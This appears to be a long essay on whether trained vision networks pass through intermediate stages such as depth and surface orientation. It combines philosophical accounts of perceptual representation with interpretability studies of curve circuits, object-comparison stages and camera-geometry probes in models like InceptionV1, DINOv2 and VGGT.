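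Convolutional networks and transformers both reuse weights across the image, which could help them meet Davies's test. If such a network computes slopes from depths, the same weights can do so in the top left corner and the bottom right. But brick and carpet could still activate different units, and so rely on different weights within the shared set.

The other feature is the small depth subspace that Zhou and colleagues found in networks such as DINOv2. If a network's activations for a brick wall and a carpet at the same distance have the same value along a depth direction, this value could be the shared feature Davies was looking for, even if the activations otherwise differ. A linear probe that works on both surfaces doesn't prove that they share a feature, since the probe could add up different cues for each. Researchers would also have to show that a single later mechanism takes its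 input from that direction for both surfaces.

### Wired-in rules and explicit data

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended the classical view that the mind works like a digital computer, against the rival view that it works like a neural network. But they accepted that even a classical computer can have its rules wired in, though its data structures, the symbols it works on, have to be explicit.

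A pocket calculator can subtract without storing any statement about subtraction. It holds the numbers 4.75 and 4 in its memory as symbols, and a fixed circuit subtracts them. Every computer needs some wired-in operations. If it had to look up how to follow every rule, it would also have to look up how to follow those instructions, and so on, and it would never begin.

A classical version of Marr's theory could store a depth map and use a fixed circuit to turn it into surface normals. The depth map would be an intermediate representation whether or not the system also stored an explicit rule for computing the normals. So even on the classical view, researchers can identify intermediate states without finding explicit rules.

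Fodor and Pylyshyn disagreed with supporters of neural networks mainly about the structure of the states. They thought that both classical and neural network theories include representations, but that only classical theories require representations whose parts combine like words in a sentence. "The cup is in front of the chair" and "the chair is in front of the cup" have the same parts in a different order. A depth map can record either arrangement by assigning distances to pixels, without symbols for "cup", "chair" or "in front of".

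This complicates Egan's contrast between models with rule-governed operations and connectionist models (neural networks). The contrast is clear if "rule-governed" means following a stored program that manipulates symbols. But if embodying a rule is enough, the subtracting unit is both rule-governed and connectionist, because it follows the same rule as the program and is a small neural network that represents information by activations. Hatfield similarly argues that networks could carry out Marr's early stages with rules in their connections instead of in symbolic form.

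Intermediate states don't even require embodied rules. A system could compute depth with one network and then look up the slope in a table. It would still have a depth state followed by a slope state, and changing the depth state would still change the slope. But such a sequence is easier to establish if a single mechanism computes slope for all depths. If researchers find that a few changes in depth have the right effect on slope, they then have a reason to expect the same for other depths, whereas with a table they would have to check each entry.

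Tyler Burge defends a similar combination for human perception in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He argues that perceptual states represent things in the world and that regular principles govern how one state leads to another, but that the perceptual system does not represent these principles. A person's visual system may work in a way that fits the principle that light usually comes from above without containing it as a belief or an instruction.

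Burge also rejects the idea that the visual system reasons from sensations as evidence. He looks for representation in constancies, which are abilities to perceive the same property despite changes in the light reaching the eye. For instance, a white page still looks white in the shade.

### Orlandi's case against intermediate representations

Orlandi goes further and denies that vision needs intermediate representations. In this account, vision relies on regularities in the environment to get from light on the retina to representations of edges, objects and scenes.

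Orlandi's main analogy is an optical fire alarm. It shines a beam of light through a small chamber. Smoke scatters some of the light onto a sensor, which sets off the alarm. This works because smoke scatters light and usually comes from fires, but the alarm stores neither fact. We can describe the alarm as inferring that there is a fire, but this adds nothing to the explanation.

The visual system could detect edges the same way. Suppose the edges of objects often cause a certain pattern of light, and cracks cause it less often. Evolution could have wired the visual system to respond to this pattern by representing an edge. The system would usually be right, and wrong when a crack caused the pattern, without storing any assumption about which is more common. Orlandi accepts that the final result is a representation, since people base beliefs and judgments on it, but sees no need to treat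 the states leading up to it as representations.

Palmer suggested that the system's assumptions could be "embedded in the pattern of interconnections" of a neural network. Orlandi replies that if the connections represent the assumptions, the system still has a store of knowledge about the world. If they don't, talk of inference is only a metaphor. This is a reasonable objection to calling the process inference, but it doesn't show that the connections have no role. The unit's weights cause it to subtract without representing a subtraction rule. Such an embodied rule fits Orlandi's account of wiring, so Orlandi and Burge could agree about the rules while disagreeing about the states.

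Supporters of inference often cite ambiguous figures, such as the drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit. The experience changes while the drawing stays the same, which seems to show that the visual system is interpreting it. Orlandi answers that "interpretation" does not explain why the experience changes when it does. A visual system could switch between two stored assumptions, but it could also rely on one fact about the world and then on another. An alarm could likewise have one signal for fires and another for running cars, and alternate between them when it detects smoke, without storing assumptions about either.

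Orlandi's own explanation is that most patterns of light have one typical cause in our environment, but a few have two. For those few, attention determines which cause a person sees, because different parts of the drawing resemble different animals. Orlandi cites findings that the part people focus on affects what they see, and that the drawing reverses less often when they have to keep their eyes still. Six-year-old bilingual children, who learn to control their attention earlier than other children, are also more likely to experience reversals.

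These findings are also compatible with inference. Looking at a different part of the drawing would give a system that makes inferences new evidence, which could lead it to a new conclusion. Orlandi claims only that the two accounts explain ambiguous figures equally well, and prefers the one without stored knowledge because it is simpler.

Simplicity matters less for artificial networks. A vision network has many layers of activations whether or not they are needed to explain its behavior, and researchers can examine what those activations do. The fire alarm analogy would fit poorly if some activations tracked a surface's distance across changes in lighting and texture and affected the output accordingly.

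### Replies to Orlandi

Mole and Zhao (2015) argue in *Vision and abstraction* that human vision uses representations even by Orlandi's standards. In *The Innocent Eye* (2014), Orlandi set two main conditions for a representation. It must stand for something at least partly absent from the senses. It must also stand for something distal, meaning a property of the world that stays constant while the light reaching the eye changes.

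Mole and Zhao's evidence comes from an experiment by Zhao and colleagues with 56 people. Each person spent about 15 minutes looking at 400 arrangements of coloured discs. For half of them, certain colours always appeared together, such as a red disc immediately to the left of a blue one. For the rest, the first disc in each pair could have a neighbour of any other colour. After a short break, all the participants saw a single disc for a tenth of a second and, three seconds later, marked where it had been.

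People who had seen the fixed pairs placed the disc slightly closer to where its partner would have been, though they had shown no awareness of the pattern. They saw or remembered a red disc on its own as a little farther to the right. Mole and Zhao argue that the stored information was about something absent, because no blue disc was on the screen, and that it was distal, because the pairs had appeared at many different positions on the retina.

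It is hard to show that vision itself used this information, because with a three-second delay the effect could come from memory or from the choice of response. Mole and Zhao therefore point to a brain-imaging study by Kok and colleagues, in which a tone predicted the direction of moving dots. The tone affected both people's judgments and activity in the earliest visual areas of the brain. This makes a visual effect in the disc experiment more plausible but doesn't demonstrate one, and Mole and Zhao describe their conclusion as provisional. The disc experiment also concerns learned colour pairs, so even if they are right, it doesn't show whether vision passes through a representation of depth.

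Orlandi's conditions may also be too easy to meet. The light-sensitive cells of the retina add up light over time and ignore many differences in wavelength and intensity. They abstract from the changing light in a limited way, so representation might begin in the retina. The first layer of many vision networks does something similar. For example, a filter that subtracts one pixel's brightness from its neighbour's gives the same output if both pixels brighten by the same amount.

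Orlandi can exclude these cases by requiring representations to be available to the whole system, but this also excludes most intermediate states by definition. It would be more informative to ask what we can explain by calling a state a representation. For the first-layer filter, it may be enough to say that it responds to a difference in brightness. If a state in a middle layer stays the same for a brick wall and a plaster wall at the same distance, calling it a representation of depth explains what the two cases have in common.

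Kiefer (2017), in *Literal Perceptual Inference*, argues instead that perception can be real inference without stored rules or a language-like code. Following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, Kiefer describes inference as making a set of beliefs fit together better while changing them as little as possible. Kiefer's simplest example is a network that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1983. Each unit stands for a hypothesis and is either on or off. The probability that a unit turns on can match the probability of its hypothesis under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given evidence.

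Orlandi's edges and cracks show how this works. Suppose that edges are four times as common as cracks, and that an edge is twice as likely as a crack to produce a certain pattern of light. When the pattern appears, the odds of an edge are 4 × 2 = 8 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.89. A unit can get the same result from

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w))

where b, its bias, is ln 4 and w, the weight on the pattern, is ln 2. The sum is about 2.08, which again gives 0.89. The bias corresponds to how common edges are, and the weight to how strongly the pattern indicates one.

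Orlandi could say that this unit relies on the fact that edges are common, while Kiefer would treat it as part of an inference in which the bias carries background knowledge. They could agree on every number in the unit, but they disagree about whether its states represent anything. This matters because a step can preserve truth only if the states before and after it can be true or false.

Kiefer answers that a state can represent something through its place in a larger structure. A dot on a map represents a town because its position relative to other dots corresponds to the town's position relative to other towns. Similarly, the activations for a cup, a chair and a wall could represent depth if the relations between them matched the relations between the objects' distances, even if no single unit gave a distance in metres.

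However, Kiefer adds that this account may exclude simple feedforward systems, which pass information only from input to output. Most of the networks in this research, including DINOv2 and CLIP, process an image in a single such pass. In Hinton and Sejnowski's network, the units keep influencing one another until they settle on a consistent set of hypotheses. Image generators that refine a picture over many steps are somewhat closer to that network, but repeated processing alone does not make their activations fit together as a set of beliefs would.

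### What each view would expect in a network

Most of these authors were writing about people, but their views suggest different things to look for in a trained vision network:

| View | Between image and output | From one state to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Language-like descriptions of shape, distance and size | Rules that the network stores and consults |
| Fodor and Pylyshyn | Symbols whose parts recur in new combinations | Stored or wired-in rules |
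| Davies, as Budding adapts him | Similar activations for inputs that fit the same rule | One mechanism for all of those inputs |
| Hatfield | Information about surfaces, without concepts | Connections that carry out rules without stating them |
| Burge | States that track a property through changes in light | Regular principles that the network does not represent |
| Orlandi | Activations that respond to the image but represent nothing | Wiring that relies on regularities in the world |
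| Kiefer | Activations whose relations match those in the scene | Changes that make the activations fit together better |

Only Rock's view requires a stored rule for the step from depth to slope. The experiments described so far are weak evidence against it, because they found no such rule but did not test for one. A stronger reason to doubt that these networks contain such rules is that ordinary weights can produce the same outputs, as they do in the subtracting unit.

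Researchers could help to decide between Burge's and Orlandi's views by varying the slanted wall's material and lighting while keeping its distance and slant fixed, as in the test suggested earlier for depth cues. The result would favour Burge if one part of the activations stayed constant and changing that part altered the network's output as a change in distance should. Orlandi's description would be more accurate if each material had its own set of cues leading directly to the output.

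Researchers could then weaken whatever part of the network turns depth into slope and test all the materials again. If the network's slope estimates changed in the same way for every material, it would have a common mechanism of the kind Davies described. If only its estimate for the brick wall changed, it might have a separate mechanism for each material. The network could still have a depth stage in either case, but researchers would have to trace the connections between its depth and slope states to learn how it gets from one to the other.

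## Tracing the computation between stages in trained networks

Researchers can inspect the weights of a trained network to try to work out how one state produces the next. They call a group of features and the weights that connect them a circuit. The clearest circuit so far in a vision network turns lines into curves, a task Marr assigned to the primal sketch. Other studies have traced later steps in less detail.

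### From lines to curves

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that Google researchers designed in 2014 to classify photographs. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied ten of its units that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. They labelled the units in the early layers by the kinds of image that activate them, then read the weights between the labelled units to trace how they connect.

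The earliest units respond to changes in brightness at particular orientations. Later units combine these into lines and rough curves, which the ten curve units then combine. A curve unit has positive weights on the units that detect lines tangent to its curve, meaning lines that touch the curve and run in the same direction at that point.

A simplified unit for detecting an arch could check the left, middle and right of a small area:

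s = u_L − d_L + h_M + d_R − u_R

Here u, d and h are the activations of units for lines that, from left to right, slope up, slope down or run horizontally. An arch slopes up on the left, is flat in the middle and slopes down on the right, so it gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A straight horizontal line gives 1, and an upside-down arch gives −1. Rotating the pattern of weights produces a unit for a curve at another orientation. The ten real units have almost the same pattern in different rotations, so explaining one mostly explains the others.

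To check their explanation, the researchers wrote a small program that set the weights of an empty network without copying any from InceptionV1. The replacement had five layers, hundreds of units and about 50,000 weights. They gave both networks artificial curves of various radii and orientations and compared the activations. The hand-made curve units responded much like the original ones but handled colours and textures less well, so the program captured the main idea of the circuit but not everything it does.

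The program contains an explicit rule that makes the weights positive along the tangent. The network it produced and InceptionV1 both contain only weights. Researchers can therefore write the step from lines to curves as a rule, although neither network stores one. By Davies's criterion, InceptionV1 may embody ten narrow rules instead of one general rule about curves, because each orientation has its own weights.

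The companion article *Curve Detectors* reports curve units in every vision model the researchers had explored in detail. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a similar circuit in a vision transformer. Line features combine into a curve feature, which combines with more line features into a detector for the upper half of a curve. The same study found features for precise positions in the image that combine into features for broader regions. A network could use these position features to judge depth from height in the picture, though the study connects them with the layout of objects.

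The ten units do not cover every orientation. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve features, which fill most of the gaps. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) used a method that groups several directions into a block, and found that one block covers all orientations as a continuous loop. On this description, the network represents a single angle, θ, and each unit or dictionary entry responds to one range of angles.

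The block also explains why some curve units respond the same way to a curve and its upside-down version. These units depend on a component that repeats every 180 degrees, such as cos 2θ. For curves at 30 and 210 degrees, cos θ is 0.87 and −0.87, but cos 2θ is 0.5 for both.

As with other feature dictionaries, the same activations can be described in more than one way, here as many separate detectors or as one continuous angle. The slant and tilt of a surface are also continuous angles, so a search for a separate unit for each slant might find only fragments of a surface-orientation stage.

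### From objects to comparisons

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) looked for stages in vision transformers that judge whether two objects are the same. They fine-tuned networks such as CLIP and DINOv2 on pictures of two simple objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. The correct answer was "same" only if both shape and colour matched.

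In a harder task, each picture had two pairs of objects, and the network had to classify whether the pairs showed the same relation, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. CLIP and DINOv2 classified at least 97 per cent of new test pictures correctly on both tasks.

The attention step in each layer has several heads working in parallel, each with its own pattern of which tokens draw information from which. Lepori and colleagues measured how much each object's patches drew on patches outside that object. In CLIP, early heads mostly moved information within an object, and this peaked at layer 3 of 12. In the two-object task, attention from one object to the other peaked at layer 6. In the harder task, attention within a pair peaked at layer 5, followed by attention between the pairs. Nobody had built this order into the network, though a programmer might choose the same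 one.

Using interchange interventions, Lepori and colleagues found that the early layers pass on shape and colour in separate subspaces. In a picture of a red square and a blue square, replacing the colour part of the blue square's activations with that of a red object changed the network's answer from "different" to "same". From layer 5 onwards, swaps in the objects' patches no longer worked reliably, probably because the network had already used the information or moved it elsewhere.

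Lepori and colleagues then tested whether the comparison works for colours and shapes that the network had never processed. In a picture where only the colours differed, for example, they gave both objects the same artificial colour vector, which should change the answer to "same". This worked best when the new vector was the sum of two real ones, and fairly well when it was a mixture of two. Vectors with each number sampled separately from its usual range had limited success, and completely random vectors had none. They conclude that the comparison is somewhat abstract and doesn't rely on memorised objects.

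A lookup table of exact colour pairs would have no entry for a mixture, but a cruder table could still pass this test. If the network treated every vector as the nearest of its 16 colours, two identical mixtures might both count as red, and the table entry for red and red would give "same". Researchers could rule this out by testing two slightly different mixtures that are both closest to red, which a true comparison should still distinguish.

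The harder task provides better evidence of abstraction. From about layer 5, a linear probe could read whether the objects in each pair matched. Adding the probe's "different" direction to the activations of a matching pair made the network respond as if the pair did not match, whatever its shapes and colours. Adding the direction for the pair's existing relation had little effect. However, the edit worked reliably only at layer 5. The probe remained accurate in all later layers, so those layers may carry the information without using it.

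Some networks had no clear switch from objects to comparisons, including a DINO network on the harder task and a network that learned the easier task from scratch. Lepori and colleagues trained more networks from scratch with two additional losses. One rewarded the network for keeping shape and colour in separate subspaces, and the other rewarded attention in the expected order. These are the percentages of correct answers:

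| Task | Additional loss | New pictures | New combinations of shape and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | None | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| Two objects | Separate subspaces | 94.6 | 86.1 |
| Two objects | Attention order | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| Two pairs | None | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Two pairs | Separate subspaces | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Two pairs | Attention order | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Two pairs | Both | 94.1 | 77.4 |

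Either loss was enough for the easier task, but the harder task required both. Stages can therefore help a network learn a task from limited data. CLIP and DINOv2 did not need the extra losses, perhaps because they had already learned from far more images.

These experiments are good evidence that a network can develop distinct stages without explicit rules, but the objects were flat shapes and the tasks did not require the networks to represent depth. Lepori and colleagues also leave it to future work to identify exactly which parts of the network make the comparison. Unlike the account of the curve circuit, theirs is not detailed enough for someone to write a replacement by hand.

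### From matching points to camera geometry

Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, examined a step closer to depth in VGGT and two similar networks, DUSt3R and Depth Anything 3, which reconstruct scenes from photographs. Traditional programs for this task first match points between photographs, then use the matches to calculate where the cameras were, and finally calculate the depth of each point. Bratulić and colleagues asked whether the networks do something similar.

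They focused on the fundamental matrix, F, a 3 by 3 grid of numbers that depends only on the two cameras. Suppose that a point appears at position (u, v) in one photograph and (u′, v′) in the other. If x = (u, v, 1) and x′ = (u′, v′, 1), then every pair of matching points satisfies

x′ᵀFx = 0

The simplest case is a camera that moves sideways without turning. The rows of F are then (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0), and the equation becomes

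v − v′ = 0

Every point therefore stays at the same height in both photographs. If the handle of a cup is at (120, 80) in one, it must be somewhere on row 80 in the other. Its position along that row depends on its depth, because near points shift more than far ones. The fundamental matrix limits where a match can be but contains no depths.

The matrix has nine entries, but multiplying them all by the same number doesn't affect the equation, so eight pairs of matching points are normally enough to calculate it. Traditional programs often calculate it this way.

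None of the three networks had learned to output the fundamental matrix. Bratulić and colleagues trained a two-layer probe on each layer to predict it, then measured roughly how far, in pixels, the true matches were from the positions the predicted matrix allowed. In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the error fell suddenly around layers 12 to 14 and kept falling until the last layer. In DUSt3R, it was already low in the early layers of the part that combines the two photographs. A linear probe gave the same pattern with larger errors, so the pattern does not depend on the probe's hidden layer.

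The probes' eventual success is not surprising, because VGGT learned to output each camera's position, direction and lens settings, from which the fundamental matrix can be calculated. The sudden improvement is more informative. Depth Anything 3's design partly explains when the improvement happens, because patches cannot receive information from other photographs before layer 9. VGGT can combine information from different photographs throughout its 24 layers, so its design doesn't explain the delay in the same way.

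Bratulić and colleagues also checked whether attention connects matching points. For each patch in one photograph, they found the patch in the other that received the most attention. In VGGT, this was the correct match for many heads from about layer 10 to layer 16, starting just before the fundamental matrix became easy to read. Earlier layers tended to match parts of the same kind, such as the leg of one chair with the leg of another.

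To test whether the network uses these matches, the researchers switched off the heads that matched points best and measured the effect on the network's camera predictions. In VGGT, switching off just four heads in one layer made the predictions much worse. Switching off heads in randomly chosen early or late layers made little difference.

Heads that do not match points, taken from the same middle layers, would have been a better comparison, since those layers may be important for other reasons. A narrower edit, which removed only the attention between patches that truly matched, gives more specific evidence. It usually did some damage too, though less, perhaps because neighbouring patches still provided approximate matches. Bratulić and colleagues caution that the heads may also compute other things that the camera predictions depend on.

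### Whether the networks follow the textbook order

VGGT's layers roughly follow the textbook order of matching first and geometry second, since matching begins a few layers earlier and disrupting it harms the geometry. But the two overlap, because matching continues after the fundamental matrix becomes readable. VGGT might use a rough estimate of the camera positions to improve its matches, then use those matches to improve the estimate. Researchers could test this by disrupting the camera information around layer 13 and checking the matches at layers 15 and 16. In DUSt3R, matching and geometry both appear early, so their order is unclear.

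Covering part of the picture makes the order of the stages less clear. When Bratulić and colleagues covered patches of an object in one photograph with white squares, about half of the heads that had matched those patches still picked the right location. VGGT's error hardly rose, while the errors of two methods that match points and then calculate the matrix clearly rose.

A head cannot match a white square to a chair leg by appearance. The network must rely on the surrounding patches, on what it has learned about objects, or on both. VGGT builds on DINOv2, which learned to fill in missing parts of images during training, and Bratulić and colleagues suggest that VGGT does the same here. If knowledge of chairs helps it match points before it has worked out the scene's geometry, VGGT is more like the programs Marr criticised than like his own theory.

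VGGT also used subtle cues in scenes with several identical objects arranged in a circle. Traditional methods could not find reliable matches, but VGGT did better when uneven lighting produced shadows that distinguished the objects. When the lighting was also symmetrical, every method failed because nothing distinguished one match from another.

All three networks, including VGGT, learned from data with known 3D geometry, so the results do not show that a network such as DINOv2 develops a similar sequence by itself from single images. The fundamental matrix describes the cameras, so finding it in a layer does not show that the layer contains a map of surface depth.

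### The missing circuits for depth and surface normals

No published study appears to have traced a circuit from image cues to depth, or from depth to surface normals, in a general vision network such as DINOv2 or CLIP. Abidin and colleagues describe the internal decision processes as largely opaque even in networks built to estimate depth. They note that existing tools can highlight important regions of an image but do not show how a particular cue contributes to the depth estimate.

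Fel and colleagues came closest when they found perspective, shadow and texture features in DINOv2. They labelled some of these features but, unlike the researchers who studied curves, did not trace the weights that produce them. Someone would still have to find out how DINOv2 builds a perspective feature from lines.

A circuit that computes surface normals from depth would be easier to recognise because it would have to differentiate depth, which gives researchers a precise prediction to test. In a transformer, an attention head would have to bring depth information from a neighbouring patch, and later weights would have to subtract one depth from the other. If researchers raised only the farther depth on the slanted wall, from 4.75 to 5 metres, the network's estimate of the slope should increase from 0.75 to 1. Raising both depths equally should not change the estimate.

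But such a circuit may not exist. In the large DINOv2, surface normals were easiest to read three layers earlier than depth, so the network may compute orientation directly from cues such as texture and perspective. This would be compatible with Marr's theory and would rule out only the idea that the network gets its normals by differentiating a depth map.

Depth circuits are also harder to trace than curve circuits. The hand-made curve network had about 50,000 weights, while a base-size vision transformer has about 86 million. A researcher can tell from a picture whether a unit responds to curves. For depth, the researcher would need controlled scenes to test whether a unit responds to depth itself or only to a depth cue, before reading any weights.

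### Prospects for complete accounts

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a network they can hope to explain, and two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain everything. Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team had switched from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team there had aimed to break networks into understandable components and explain how they interact.

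Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult, but many of the reasons for the change are about urgency. AI systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigating now, and they do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Neither reason implies that researchers cannot trace a particular circuit. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) nevertheless warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow.

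Cammarata, who worked on the curve circuits, has become more optimistic. Researchers had come to believe that networks represent unrelated concepts in the same units, partly because an InceptionV1 unit responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata instead blames InceptionV1's design and weak research tools. Almost no units in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary design improvements that left the network's size and training data unchanged.

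If this holds for networks such as DINOv2, researchers could trace a depth circuit through the network's own units without having to choose among learned dictionaries. But the middle layers may lack units for depth or slant even if the last layer is easy to interpret. A classifier's last layer is close to the object labels, which people already have words for.

Most of the other recent evidence comes from language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many units, but those units generally represented related concepts. If depth is spread out similarly, researchers might be able to understand each unit but still have to trace many of them.

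In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 units in the parts of each layer that a language model had selected for a given token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many units 23 models of different sizes needed to keep the rise in loss to the same level. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of units rose about twentyfold. Larger networks may therefore leave researchers with more to explain, even if each unit is easy to understand.

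Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, also regard complexity as the main obstacle, since researchers can already record every weight and activation. They want a theory of how networks learn but do not expect it to describe everything, because a map as detailed as the world would be as large as the world. A search for Marr's stages doesn't need a complete description either. The work on curves succeeded while much of InceptionV1 remained unexplained, and researchers could likewise trace how a network gets from depth to surface orientation without knowing how it recognises a cup.
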